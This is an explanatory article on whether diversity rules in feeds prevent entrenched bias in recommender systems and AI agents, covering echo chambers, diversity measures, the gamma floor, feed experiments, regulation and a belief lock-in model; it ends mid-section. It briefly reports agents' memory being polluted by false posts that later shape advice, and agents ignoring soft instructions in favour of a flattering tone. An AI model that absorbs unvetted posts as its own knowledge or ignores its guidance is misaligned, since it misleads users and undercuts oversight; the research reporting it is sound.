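# Diversity rules for AI systems that learn from feeds, and whether they prevent echo chambers

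## What a diversity rule is and why it might prevent entrenched bias

A diversity rule requires the feed an AI system learns from to contain varied topics, opposing viewpoints, different sources or direct challenges. The feed may consist of posts, news articles, clicks or messages. Concern about narrow feeds began with recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media and news sites, and now extends to AI systems that read feeds themselves. If a system's behaviour affects what it reads next, a slight bias can grow and become entrenched, meaning that the system no longer responds to contrary evidence as it should. A diversity rule is meant to prevent this by keeping other material in the feed.

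### An agent that reads a feed

A language-model agent is a language model that acts repeatedly without a person prompting each action. One such agent might open a social platform every day, read some posts, reply to a few, write one of its own and save notes for the next day. The platform records which posts the agent replied to and shows it more like them. On Monday the agent happens to reply to two posts in favour of lower taxes, and on Tuesday its feed has four. Its notes now contain arguments for lower taxes, and its own post repeats one of them. Most of the accounts that like the post already agree with it. On Wednesday the feed has six posts in favour of lower taxes, even though nobody set out to persuade the agent.

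Agents of roughly this kind exist. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents. A timer called the heartbeat wakes the agent to check mail, news feeds or social platforms while its user is away. Many OpenClaw agents have accounts on Moltbook, a Reddit-style social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent on Moltbook wakes every 30 minutes to four hours, fetches new instructions from the platform, browses, replies and votes.

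Moltbook sorts its feeds by "Hot", "New" or "Top", so what a reader sees depends more on the votes of many accounts than on that reader's own history. X (formerly Twitter) is closer to the imagined case. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, X's published feed code ranks every post by the probability that the user will engage with it, which it estimates from the user's past likes, replies and shares.

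A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's output shapes its later input. The University of Rochester's *Your social media feed is built to agree with you* describes how a platform shows more posts questioning climate change to a user who pauses on one. Part of this loop also appears among AI agents. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month, found that they posted more after one of their posts drew many upvotes, and that their later posts drifted away from the personas their owners had given them. Approval therefore changes what agents write, but these data don't show whether it also narrows their opinions.

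### Context, memory and weights

Learning from a feed can mean three different things. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of memory in AI systems, distinguishes between the text a model is currently processing, the records it keeps outside itself, and the knowledge in its weights, the numbers set during training.

The context is the text a model can see while it writes a reply. A post in the context can influence that reply and then leave no trace. Dube and colleagues inspected one representative Moltbook agent and counted about 25,300 tokens (word pieces) of instructions, tool descriptions, identity files and logs before any posts arrived. A typical post of 200 tokens made up less than 0.8% of the whole. They conclude that the feed only weakly influences what agents write. The percentage shows how much other text bears on the answer, but it can't establish their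 conclusion on its own, since a model told to answer a post will attend to it however short it is. Liang and colleagues note that models attend most to the beginning and end of the context and tend to overlook the middle, so the middle is a poor place for a diversity rule to put the opposing view.

Memory, in the narrower sense of stored notes, lasts longer. An OpenClaw agent keeps daily notes and a file of long-term knowledge, and it reads them in later sessions. Accounts differ on how easily a post gets into those files. Dube and colleagues say that the agent discards what it browsed after each cycle unless it explicitly writes something down, a limit they call "goldfish-horizon cognition". Zhang and colleagues say that background reading shares a session with the user's own conversation and stays there until a reset. In some configurations, a model also selects parts of old material to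 copy into the long-term notes before the software compresses it. The two teams looked at different releases of OpenClaw, and settings vary, so they may both be right. In both accounts, a post has to get into the notes to persist across sessions. Zhang and colleagues add that the source is often lost when a note is saved, so weeks later a stranger's post looks like the agent's own knowledge.

Weights change only through further training, but then the change affects everything the model does. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) states the idealised version in one line:

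P_{t+1} = Q_t

Here Q_t is the distribution of next words in the training data for a given context, and P_{t+1} is the distribution the model predicts after training on that data. If 80% of the continuations of a sentence about tax favour a cut, the retrained model generates a continuation favouring a cut with probability 0.8. Once earlier versions of the model have written part of the data, Q_t depends on P_t, so the model's earlier predictions influence its later ones through the weights learned in training.

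Information that an agent keeps in notes can also be trained into its weights. *Route to Remember* (2026) did this with an agent's memory of its user. The memory worked well for recent material but faded as facts aged, and the agent could not detect when a fact had never been recorded. The difference between notes and weights matters for undoing a bias, because a person can open a notes file and delete a one-sided line, but the weights contain no such line.

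### Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers

A system may hold a one-sided view because it never receives opposing views, or because it receives them but gives them no weight. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls the first condition an epistemic bubble and the second an echo chamber.

In an epistemic bubble, relevant voices are missing, often by accident, without anyone having attacked them. This can happen when someone gets the news from friends chosen for being good company. Nguyen imagines a social network made up entirely of intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. Someone with this network would hear all about new developments in opera but might miss that the country was sliding into fascism, because even reliable sources can leave out important subjects.

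Members of an echo chamber hear outside voices but distrust them. Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community that creates a large gap in trust between members and non-members by discrediting outsiders and inflating the credentials of insiders. Members must agree with certain core beliefs, including the beliefs that maintain this gap.

More exposure to outside views should fix a bubble, because the people inside have no prior reason to dismiss outsiders and can be persuaded by an argument they hadn't heard. In an echo chamber, people have already been given a reason to dismiss the same argument. In Nguyen's toy example, a cult leader teaches that alien ghosts from Mars control everyone outside the group, and that these people will deny it. When an outsider does deny it, the leader's prediction comes true, which gives the followers some reason to trust the leader more. The philosopher Endre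 Begby calls this "evidential preemption". Where such a mechanism is in place, exposure can make the problem worse.

Nguyen proposes repairing trust instead. His example is Derek Black, who grew up in a neo-Nazi family and became a young star of white nationalist radio. Black left the movement after Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish fellow student, kept inviting him to Shabbat dinners and slowly won his trust. This is a single case, and Nguyen admits he does not know how to produce such trust reliably. His argument explains how exposure could fail, but not how often it does. It is mostly conceptual, with support from Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's study of the American talk-radio host Rush Limbaugh and his audience.

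An agent's notes could create a similar distrust. Suppose the notes file contains the line "this newspaper invents its figures", and a diversity rule then places an article from that newspaper in the feed. The warning is already in the context when the article arrives, so the model discounts the article. This distrust has the same effect as in an echo chamber, although a lone agent is not a community and so isn't an echo chamber in Nguyen's full sense.

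Most technical papers use "echo chamber" for both conditions. According to Tech Policy Press, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term for the internet in 2001, and the activist Eli Pariser popularised "filter bubble" in 2011. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, reviewed 129 studies and chose to call both ideas echo chambers because researchers describe them so similarly. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks*, offer a formal definition that does not include trust. Under this definition, a user is in an echo chamber if everything in their feed comes from a large enough group of accounts whose beliefs are all within a small distance of the user's own.

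If an echo chamber is defined by what a user sees, a diversity rule can end it by adding a few posts from strangers to the feed, even if the user believes none of them. Nguyen finds the same confusion in reverse among some social scientists, who showed that American liberals and conservatives visit the same news sites and concluded that echo chambers do not exist. Their data is evidence only against bubbles, in which people don't encounter other views, because people can read the same newspaper and trust it to very different degrees.

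### Topics, viewpoints and sources

"Diversity" is about as hard to define as "echo chamber". *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?* (Bengani, Stray and Thorburn, 2023) lists variety of sources, viewpoints, topics and media formats among its common meanings. Variety of formats hardly matters for entrenched bias, but the other kinds do, and a feed can score perfectly on one of them while failing on the rest.

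Topic diversity is how evenly a feed is spread over subjects. A standard measure, which Wang and colleagues include in their survey, is entropy:

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

where p_k is the share of the feed that belongs to topic k. Take ten posts, two each on tax, housing, football, vaccines and film. Every share is 0.2, so H = log₂(5), or about 2.32 bits, the highest value that five topics allow. Now suppose both tax posts argue for a tax cut. The entropy is still 2.32 bits. As far as tax is concerned, the reader has heard one side.

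Viewpoint diversity is how evenly a feed is spread over positions on the same question. The same entropy formula can measure it, with positions as the categories. The two tax posts above have a viewpoint entropy of zero. Replacing one of them with an argument for higher taxes raises it to 1 bit and leaves the topic entropy unchanged. A feed of ten tax posts, five on each side, has 1 bit of viewpoint entropy but no topic diversity. Researchers also use the cross-cutting ratio, the share of posts in a feed that oppose the reader's position. Measuring viewpoint diversity requires a person or a classifier to decide what the positions are, which is usually harder than identifying the posts' topics.

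Sources are independent when their errors do not come from one another or from a common origin. Nguyen borrows Wittgenstein's example of a man who buys several copies of the same newspaper and treats each copy as further proof of the headline. The followers of an imaginary Guru Jane, who repeat whatever she says, provide no more evidence than those extra copies. The way sources are chosen can also undermine their independence. If someone picks advisers because they favour the Paleo diet, the advisers' agreement is weak evidence for the diet, even if each of them reached that view alone.

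Averaging several sources improves accuracy less when their errors are correlated. If n sources estimate the same quantity, each with error variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). For ten independent sources, this is 0.1σ². With a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.55σ², so the average of the ten is less accurate than the average of two independent sources. Adding a hundred more sources with the same correlation would reduce the variance only to about 0.50σ².

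Shared origins are not always a defect. Nguyen concedes, following the philosophers David Coady and Jennifer Lackey, that a scientist who takes a climate finding on trust still adds some weight to it if she has good reasons for trusting the specialists. But shared origins do seem to be a defect in feeds full of machine-written posts. *Form Without Function* (2026), another study of Moltbook, found that the agents' uniform vocabulary and flattering tone persisted when the platform's instructions changed, and attributes both to the underlying models. Ten accounts running on one model can argue both sides of a question and still share the model's mistakes. Counting accounts is also misleading, since Dube and colleagues found that 1% of Moltbook's agents produced 76% of its posts and comments.

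### Forms a rule can take

The most direct diversity rule sets a minimum share for each category. For example, a platform might require at least three posts in ten to come from each side of a question. This quota is easy to check, but it protects only the categories its designer thought of. The ten-post feed above would pass any reasonable quota on topics.

A penalty for similarity needs no list of categories. The ranking program scores each candidate by its expected appeal, then subtracts something for its resemblance to the posts already chosen. Suppose the first pick is a post for a tax cut. A near-copy of it has an appeal of 0.85 and a similarity of 0.9, and a post about housing has an appeal of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.1. If the penalty is half the similarity, the near-copy scores 0.40 and the housing post 0.55, so the program picks the housing post next. The result depends on how the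 program measures similarity. Posts on opposite sides of the tax question share most of their vocabulary, so a measure that compares words may well treat the opposing argument as a repeat and leave it out.

Another weakness, according to Bengani and colleagues, is that recommender systems usually pick a pool of candidates first and then diversify it by re-ordering. Re-ordering can't help if the pool is one-sided. A quota has the same problem unless the platform can retrieve more candidates.

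Choosing items at random avoids the designer's blind spots but reproduces any imbalance in the pool. If nine in ten posts about tax favour a cut, about nine in ten of the randomly chosen tax posts will too. TikTok's version is not fully random, since the company says it mixes in recommendations that might fall outside a person's expressed preferences.

Another diversity rule assigns an opponent, either a person or a second agent, to argue against whatever the system has just said. The opponent responds to the specific claim, which a random post from the other side seldom does. But an opponent that runs on the same model as the system is not an independent source, and it may argue its assigned position weakly.

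The simplest form is an instruction to consult sources from all sides before answering. This leaves the system to decide what the sides are, which sources represent them, and whether to follow the instruction at all. *Form Without Function* gives some reason to doubt that it will comply. On Moltbook, hard constraints changed the agents' behaviour overnight, while the agents largely ignored softer guidance. This evidence comes from one platform in its first months, but enforcing a rule in software is plainly different from giving a model the same rule as an instruction.

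### The argument in five steps

Written out, the case for a diversity rule runs as follows.

1. The feedback loop narrows the system's inputs.
2. The narrowing causes the bias.
3. The rule restores what is missing.
4. The system updates properly on what the rule restores.
5. The gain exceeds the cost.

Eight cases, from recommender systems to an assistant deployed on X, test these steps. A rule that looks sensible can still fail at any one of them. If each step had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole argument would hold about a third of the time.

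Some theoretical work supports the idea that the loop narrows inputs. Risco and Lleonart-Anguix (2024), in *Feed for good?*, model a platform that maximises engagement and find that its algorithm relies too heavily on similarities between users and locks them in echo chambers. The result depends on the platform's goal of maximising engagement. A chronological feed doesn't select posts for engagement, so any narrowing there has to come from whom the reader follows.

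The causal step, that the feed produces the bias, is easier to overlook. A language model has leanings from its training, often called its base-model prior, and may favour a tax cut before it has read any posts. Its instructions and identity file may also bias it. Widening the feed would not remove those causes. To tell them apart from the feed's effect, an experimenter has to vary the feed while holding the model fixed, and then vary the model while holding the feed fixed. Good evidence in the feed might still correct a bias that began elsewhere, so finding that the feed was not the cause would weaken the case for the rule as prevention more than as treatment.

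A diversity rule can restore what a feed is missing only if it targets the right kind of diversity. For example, requiring a mix of topics does nothing for a feed that lacks a range of viewpoints. Requiring a mix of viewpoints does little if both sides copy their figures from the same faulty report.

Proper updating means that each item moves the system as far as its evidence warrants. Wang and colleagues give a simple model of how beliefs respond to a feed:

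b(t+1) = b(t) + η(μ(t) − b(t))

where b is the reader's position, μ is the average position of the posts in the feed, and η, between 0 and 1, is how readily the reader moves. Put opinions on tax on a scale from −1 (raise it) to +1 (cut it). A reader at 0.2 with η = 0.1 sees ten posts, all at 0.6, and moves to 0.24. A rule now swaps four of them for posts at −0.6. The average falls to 0.12, and the reader moves to 0.192 instead, slightly back towards the middle. But if the reader gives those four posts no weight at all, the average of what remains is still 0.6, and the reader ends at 0.24 as if there were no rule. The first outcome is a bubble, and the second is a chamber.

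The model can't represent the second outcome as it stands, because η is the same for every post. It is also crude in two other ways. If the feed matches the reader exactly, μ equals b and the belief doesn't change, so the loop alone can hold a belief in place but can't make it more extreme unless the feed is more extreme than the reader. The mistake of the man with the newspapers also appears here, because ten copies of a post pull ten times as hard as one.

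One drawback of a diversity rule is that every post it inserts displaces another. Filtering can be reasonable. Nguyen remarks that the world has too many supposed sources of information, many of them terrible, and that distrust is sometimes correct: an anti-Nazi in 1930s Germany was right to discount most of what the people around him said. An agent that considers every new source is also easier to mislead. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary false posts, with no hidden commands in them, could pass from an agent's background reading into its notes and then into its advice. And where ninety-five studies in a hundred agree, a rule that gives both sides equal space makes the feed less accurate.

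## Recommender systems that must show every user a minimum of each kind of content

A recommender system learns from a feed of clicks, and it controls which clicks it can receive because people can only click on posts it shows them. Users also learn from a feed of posts. A diversity rule changes both feeds, so it may give the recommender better information about the user and may change what the user thinks. The case that it improves the recommender's information is fairly strong, but the evidence that it changes users' opinions is thin and mixed.

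### How an early guess confirms itself

Suppose a new user would click on 40% of posts arguing for higher taxes and 30% of posts arguing for a tax cut. The recommender starts with no data on this user, so it shows three posts of each kind. From then on, it always shows the kind with the higher click rate so far.

The chance that she ignores all three posts for higher taxes is 0.6³, or about 22%. The chance that she clicks on at least one of the three posts for a cut is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Both happen to about 14% of such users. If she is one of them, the estimated click rate for higher-tax posts is zero, and it stays at zero because the recommender never shows her another one. The estimate for tax-cut posts may fall, but it can't reach zero because it already includes a click, so the recommender never corrects its mistake. After a thousand more posts, it has recorded about 300 clicks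 on tax-cut posts and none on the others. Its data then appear to confirm that she prefers tax-cut posts, even if her views on tax haven't changed.

According to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), in these feedback loops popular items become more dominant with each cycle, and disadvantaged groups of users get steadily worse recommendations. The loop is rarely fully closed, because people also find things for themselves. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulates this with an "adoption rate", the probability that a user picks from the recommender's list instead of choosing independently from a wider set. At an adoption rate of 0.8, users make one choice in five independently on average, and those choices could reveal tastes that the recommender has missed.

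Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, gave a formal account of a different loop, in which the user changes. Their model represents the user's interest in an item, or a category of items, by a number μ, which is positive if she likes it and negative if she doesn't. In their simulations, every showing moves that number by a small step δ:

μ_{t+1} = μ_t + δ if she clicks, and μ_{t+1} = μ_t − δ if she does not.

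The probability of a click is 1/(1 + e^{−μ}). At μ = 1 it is about 0.73, so if δ is 0.01, her interest rises by about 0.0046 per showing on average. At μ = −1 her interest falls by the same amount. Her slight likes and dislikes therefore both grow stronger.

Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they started. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, interest in any item the recommender keeps showing forever becomes degenerate. This happens if interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a threshold and of falling when it is below. If the average drift away from the threshold also stays above some fixed size, and single steps are bounded, interest moves away permanently.

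Accurate recommendations do not prevent a user's interests from narrowing. In simulations with 100 items, shown five at a time for 5,000 steps, a recommender given the user's true interests quickly narrowed both the feed and her interests to five items. Her interests drifted most slowly when items were chosen at random, but they still drifted. Adding a little noise to the first recommender sped up the drift, because it uncovered items that reinforced themselves faster, while larger amounts of noise slowed it down. The most effective remedies were continuous random exploration and a pool of new items that grew at least in proportion to time.

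In this model, a permanent minimum keeps lowering a user's interest in a category she starts out disliking, because the rule keeps showing it to her and she keeps ignoring it. But the model assumes this behaviour rather than deriving it from observations of people. Jiang and colleagues also analyse a version in which interest settles at a fixed level however often the item appears, and in that version a minimum share would not cause this decline.

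### The gamma floor

*Bursting the Filter Bubble* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2023) proposes a minimum for each kind of content, intended for recommenders that predict users' preferences correctly. It models the platform as a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. The options are categories of content, such as fashion, sport, left-leaning news and right-leaning news, and the reward is engagement or advertising revenue. A good bandit algorithm tries the categories until it identifies the one each user likes best, then shows that user only that category, so the feed is accurate but completely one-sided.

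Their rule, which also appears in a shorter workshop paper, *Disincentivizing Polarization in Social Networks*, is

p_{ij} ≥ γ · p̄_j

where p_{ij} is the probability that user i sees category j, p̄_j is the average of that probability over all users, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. If the average user has a 0.30 chance of seeing posts for higher taxes and γ is 0.5, the floor is 0.15. Even a user who would never choose such posts gets about 15 of them in every hundred.

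With γ = 0 there is no floor, and the platform can personalise completely. With γ = 1 nobody may fall below the average in any category, so nobody can be above it either, and everyone gets the same mix. The population averages for all categories add up to 1, so the floors add up to γ. Setting γ to 0.5 therefore reserves half of every feed for the population's overall mix and leaves half for personal taste. Borgs and colleagues compare this split to a community meeting whose members spend part of their time listening to the whole group and the rest in focus groups.

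Because the floor is tied to the average, a regulator doesn't have to decide how much fashion or world news everyone needs. If no user wants a category, its average and its floor are both zero, which is sensible. But they are also zero if the recommender has mistakenly stopped showing a category to anyone, and then the rule does nothing to restore it.

### Who bears the cost

Borgs and colleagues adopted the minimum after a simpler rule failed. That rule kept each user's probability of seeing any category within a fixed amount, Δ, of the population average. Suppose 70 users like only posts for a tax cut, 30 like only posts for higher taxes, and Δ is 0.35. The platform earns most by leaving the majority's feeds unchanged and filling half of the minority's feeds with posts for a cut. Borgs and colleagues call this the tyranny of the majority. Only the minority sees more varied posts, because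 changing 30 feeds costs the platform less than changing 70.

Under the floor with γ = 0.5, the platform does best by filling 15% of each majority member's feed with posts for higher taxes, and 35% of each minority member's feed with posts for a cut. Both groups now see some posts they would not have picked, but everyone still gets mostly what they like. The two groups bear the same total burden, since 70 × 0.15 and 30 × 0.35 both equal 10.5 feeds' worth of unwanted posts. However, each minority member bears more than twice as much as each majority member.

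The rule also treats the posts of a hate group or a team of trolls just like those of a protected minority, as Borgs and colleagues acknowledge. If 1% of what the population sees comes from trolls, a γ of 0.5 requires at least 0.5% of every user's feed to come from them. A platform could exclude such posts beforehand, but someone would then have to decide which posts to exclude, and the rule was supposed to make that kind of decision unnecessary.

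A softer version taxes a platform for falling below the floor instead of forbidding it. A platform that shows a user 5% of a category when the floor is 15% pays in proportion to the ten-point shortfall. In another variant, an auditor checks only what users actually saw and charges the platform at the end of the period. This is useful because outsiders can rarely inspect a platform's internal probabilities.

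Borgs and colleagues tested these rules on real tastes by computing the best permitted feeds from the film ratings of 58 people in the MovieLens dataset. Romance fans and thriller fans got identical mixes only once γ reached about 0.9, while 0.6 was enough for horror fans and thriller fans, whose tastes are more similar. When the tax was low, the platform did better by paying some of it and continuing to personalise. Users lost only a little satisfaction, though they lost more when their tastes were further apart. The feeds were never shown to users, and disliking a thriller is milder than rejecting a political argument.

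### What the learning algorithm guarantees

A real platform has to learn its users' tastes while obeying the floors. Borgs and colleagues adapt a standard method, the upper confidence bound algorithm. For each user and category, the algorithm keeps an average of past rewards and adds a bonus, which is large when it has tried the category only a few times. In each round, it picks the combination of feeds with the highest total of these optimistic estimates among those that meet the floors. It then updates the averages with the users' reactions.

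They measure its performance by regret, the reward that the best floor-respecting policy would have earned with full knowledge of users' tastes, minus the reward that the algorithm earned. For n users, k categories and T rounds, with γ below 1, regret grows no faster than

n√(kT)

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Dividing by nT gives √(k/T) for each user in each round, so the average loss shrinks towards zero, and four times as many rounds cut it in half. When γ is 1, all users get the same mix, the algorithm can pool their reactions, and the bound drops to √(nkT). Borgs and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better. With two categories and γ no higher than one half, regret in the worst case grows at least in proportion to n√T.

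Regret in this guarantee excludes any reward lost because of the floors, since the policy used for comparison obeys them too. The bound also applies only if each user's tastes stay fixed, whereas in Jiang and colleagues' model the feed changes them. And because the reward is engagement or revenue, a platform could meet the guarantee even if every user scrolled past the added posts.

### Better information for the recommender

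A floor would correct the recommender's early guess about the user in the first example, because it would keep showing her posts that test the guess. If 15% of her feed is set aside for posts in favour of higher taxes, her next hundred posts include about 15 of them, and she clicks on about six. Her record for that kind of post goes from no clicks in three to about six in eighteen, or 33%. That is already above her 30% for tax-cut posts, so the recommender starts to favour the posts she actually prefers.

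*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* makes a similar point, that diverse content can improve learning when the system is very unsure what a user will engage with. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) reports live experiments on a large short-video service, in which exploration increased the number of videos the system could usefully recommend, and this improved users' long-term engagement. The experimenters divided both users and videos between the groups, because otherwise videos discovered through exploration in one group would have appeared in the other group's feeds and hidden the difference.

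But this argument supports exploration in general, and a permanent floor is a crude way to explore because it doesn't shrink as evidence builds up, as the bonus in the upper confidence bound algorithm does. The floor is still 15% after ten thousand posts, when the recommender's estimates of the user's tastes are very accurate and more testing would add almost nothing to them. After that point, only the floor's effect on the reader can justify it.

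### Changed opinions in the user

Several large experiments have changed what people see and then measured what they think. None tested a gamma floor, but together they tested its main components: more opposing posts, fewer agreeable ones, and some randomness.

In the autumn of 2017, Bail, Argyle and colleagues surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who visited Twitter at least three times a week (*Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, 2018). A week later, they offered a random selection of them $11 to follow a bot for a month. The bot reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and nonprofit groups on the opposing party's side. To check that participants were reading the messages, the researchers paid them up to $18 more for weekly quizzes. Participants also had to identify an animal whose picture the bot had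 posted and then deleted. About 65% of the Democrats and 57% of the Republicans accepted the offer to follow the bot.

The Republicans became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale of policy views, counting everyone who received the offer, whether or not they accepted it. For those who answered every quiz question correctly, the estimated shift was 0.60 points, but there were only 53 of them. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but that change could easily be due to chance.

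This looks like Nguyen's echo chamber, in which contact with outsiders strengthens distrust of them, but Bail and colleagues could not establish the mechanism. The bots added a lot of political content, and the amount may have mattered more than the slant. They also relayed messages from prominent partisans, who are more polarised than ordinary voters and perhaps more irritating.

Later work suggests that such backfire is uncommon. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* found few "boomerang effects", its term for backfire. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts Bail and colleagues' result with a two-month Facebook experiment by the economist Ro'ee Levy, in which opposing news reduced affective polarisation, meaning dislike of the other party and its supporters. Levy used news outlets, whereas Bail and colleagues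 used opinion leaders. The two experiments also measured different outcomes. A person can come to dislike the other side less without changing their views on issues such as tax, and entrenched bias concerns those views.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced like-minded content instead of setting a minimum for other content. For three months around the 2020 US election, they pushed down posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups in the feeds of half of their 23,377 participants. The share of like-minded content fell from 53.7% to 36.2%, but content from opposing sources rose only from 20.7% to 27.9% because much of the freed space went to sources with no clear leaning. Facebook's parent company, Meta, collaborated on the study but had no right to block the results.

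The researchers detected no effect on any of eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. They could rule out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 of zero. Participants who saw less like-minded content were more likely to react to the like-minded content they still saw, and less likely to react to any given post from the other side.

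In the same study, the median share of content from opposing sources among all adult US users was 14.7%, so a floor of 15% would have changed about half of all feeds. About one user in five got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Political posts made up only about 7% of what the median user saw. The narrowing was therefore moderate and mostly affected material that had little to do with politics.

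The null result is evidence against the claim that narrow feeds cause the bias, at least for adults with long-settled opinions, but it does not refute the claim. Nyhan and colleagues point out that adding agreeable content might polarise people more than removing it depolarises them, and that three months can't undo years of earlier use. Testing whether diversity prevents polarisation, rather than whether it reverses it as they did, would require new users and probably a much longer study.

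Randomness is a gentler intervention. In *Exploring the Role of Randomization on Belief Rigidity in Online Social Networks*, Proma, Baten and colleagues at the University of Rochester (2024) studied it on a small artificial network, recruiting 163 Americans for an hour. In each of five rounds, participants rated a statement about spending money on climate change, read the ratings and reasons of three others, and could then revise their own rating. Afterwards they chose whom to follow. In one group, participants saw the people they had chosen from a list of similar participants. In the other, they chose one of the three and the software picked the other two at random.

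Participants changed their rating 22.9% of the time in the similar group and 27.4% in the randomised group, a difference that was not statistically significant. In both groups, revisions tended to go towards the others' ratings, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.31. Part of that correlation may be an artefact, because the revision and the gap to the others' ratings are both calculated by subtracting the participant's first rating, so any random error in that rating makes them move together.

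The randomised group followed people who differed more from them, by an average of 1.55 points compared with 1.20. But they also had more such people to choose from, and those they passed over differed by 2.10 points, so they still picked the more similar people on the list. When the study was published in a journal, the University of Rochester said in its announcement that users "become more open to differing views". The preprint supports this only in that people followed a somewhat wider range of accounts when the software offered one. It doesn't show that their beliefs became less rigid.

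The most favourable evidence comes from *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Each person was randomly assigned to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. Together, the alternatives lowered affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-degree scale of warmth towards each party, the gap between people's own party and the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues equate this to about two and a half years of the long-run rise in affective polarisation in the United States. It would move an average person from the 50th to about the 49th percentile of affective polarisation.

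One of the five alternatives resembles a floor. It filled up to 15% of the feed with posts from 95 credible news sources of varied political leanings, on topics the user already followed. It reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations, the largest effect of the five. The alternative that promoted posts likely to appeal to both Democrats and Republicans had no significant effect on its own, and neither did the one that showed posts contradicting party stereotypes. The only other alternative with a significant effect promoted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage, which changes the tone of a feed more than its range of viewpoints.

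The added news did not make people measurably better informed, and those who received it reported worse experiences on the platforms. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw their usual feeds on their phones, which probably makes the estimate too low. An experiment on scattered individuals also could not show how writers would adapt if a whole platform changed its ranking. Researchers have begun to explore that question on simulated platforms whose users are language models.

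The researchers also chose the added news sources for reliability as well as balance, whereas a gamma floor passes on whatever the rest of the population is seeing. Bail and colleagues' bots drew on partisans ranging from mild to extreme, which is closer to an unfiltered floor, and their experiment backfired.

### What the law requires

China comes closest to a legal diversity rule. Its provisions on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, encourage platforms to remove duplicates and break up runs of similar content (Article 12). They also require platforms to let users switch off personalised recommendations (Article 17). In November 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies began a campaign against "information cocoons", the usual Chinese term for filter bubbles. They told platforms to set up safeguards against cocoons and to vary recommended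 content more, and prohibited them from pushing highly uniform content to keep users hooked.

Neither text sets a minimum share or defines the categories. The 2022 provisions also require platforms to uphold "mainstream values", so they seem to call for variety in topics more than in political positions, and a feed of cooking, football and approved news could satisfy them.

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users a choice of feed but does not dictate what the feed contains. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. A list of the newest posts from accounts the user follows would qualify, even if every one of those accounts held the same opinion, though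 it would stop the platform from acting on an early guess about the user's tastes. According to Stray and colleagues, earlier experiments with chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on political attitudes, and one on X found mixed effects on political opinions and none on affective polarisation.

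## A mathematical model of beliefs that circulate between an AI and its users

A recommender system selects posts that people have written, whereas a chatbot writes its own answers. But the chatbot learned what to write from people, some of whom had already consulted a chatbot. A belief can therefore pass from users to the AI and back, and when it returns it looks like confirmation from a separate source. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this loop mathematically and shows when it makes a group certain of something false. This depends on how many people are in the loop and how much trust there is between them and the AI. It does not depend on how varied their opinions are, which is a problem for most diversity rules.

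### The update equations

Suppose an AI and its users all estimate the same number, μ, such as the effect of a tax cut on employment. In every round, each agent (human or AI) takes its own measurement, which equals μ plus random noise with variance σ². After t rounds, agent i's private estimate, μ̂_i, is the average of its own measurements. The precision of this estimate, defined as one divided by its variance, is p_i = t/σ². Precision measures how much confidence the estimate justifies, and it grows by 1/σ² in every round.

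Agents also learn from one another. Each has an aggregate belief ν̂_i, with precision q_i, which combines its own measurements with the beliefs of others. Other agents can see only this aggregate. In each round, the agents update as follows:

q_i(t+1) = p_i(t+1) + Σ_j w_ij q_j(t)

ν̂_i(t+1) = [p_i(t+1) μ̂_i(t+1) + Σ_j w_ij q_j(t) ν̂_j(t)] / q_i(t+1)

An agent's new confidence is the confidence warranted by its own measurements, plus the confidence of everyone it listens to, discounted by trust. Its new belief is the average of its own estimate and theirs, weighted by confidence. The trust level w_ij is 0 if agent i ignores agent j, 0.3 if i counts 30% of j's stated confidence, and 1 if i counts all of it.

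Adding confidences is correct when the sources are independent, since two people who measured separately have twice as much evidence as one. But in this model, a user's report to the AI already includes what the AI told the user, and the AI's reply includes what the user reported earlier. Each treats the other's belief as new evidence, so they count the same measurements more than once.

The chatbot version has one AI and N − 1 users, who don't talk to one another. The AI's trust in each user is λ₁, which represents how strongly its training follows people's preferences. Each user's trust in the AI is λ₂.

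### When old confidence outgrows new evidence

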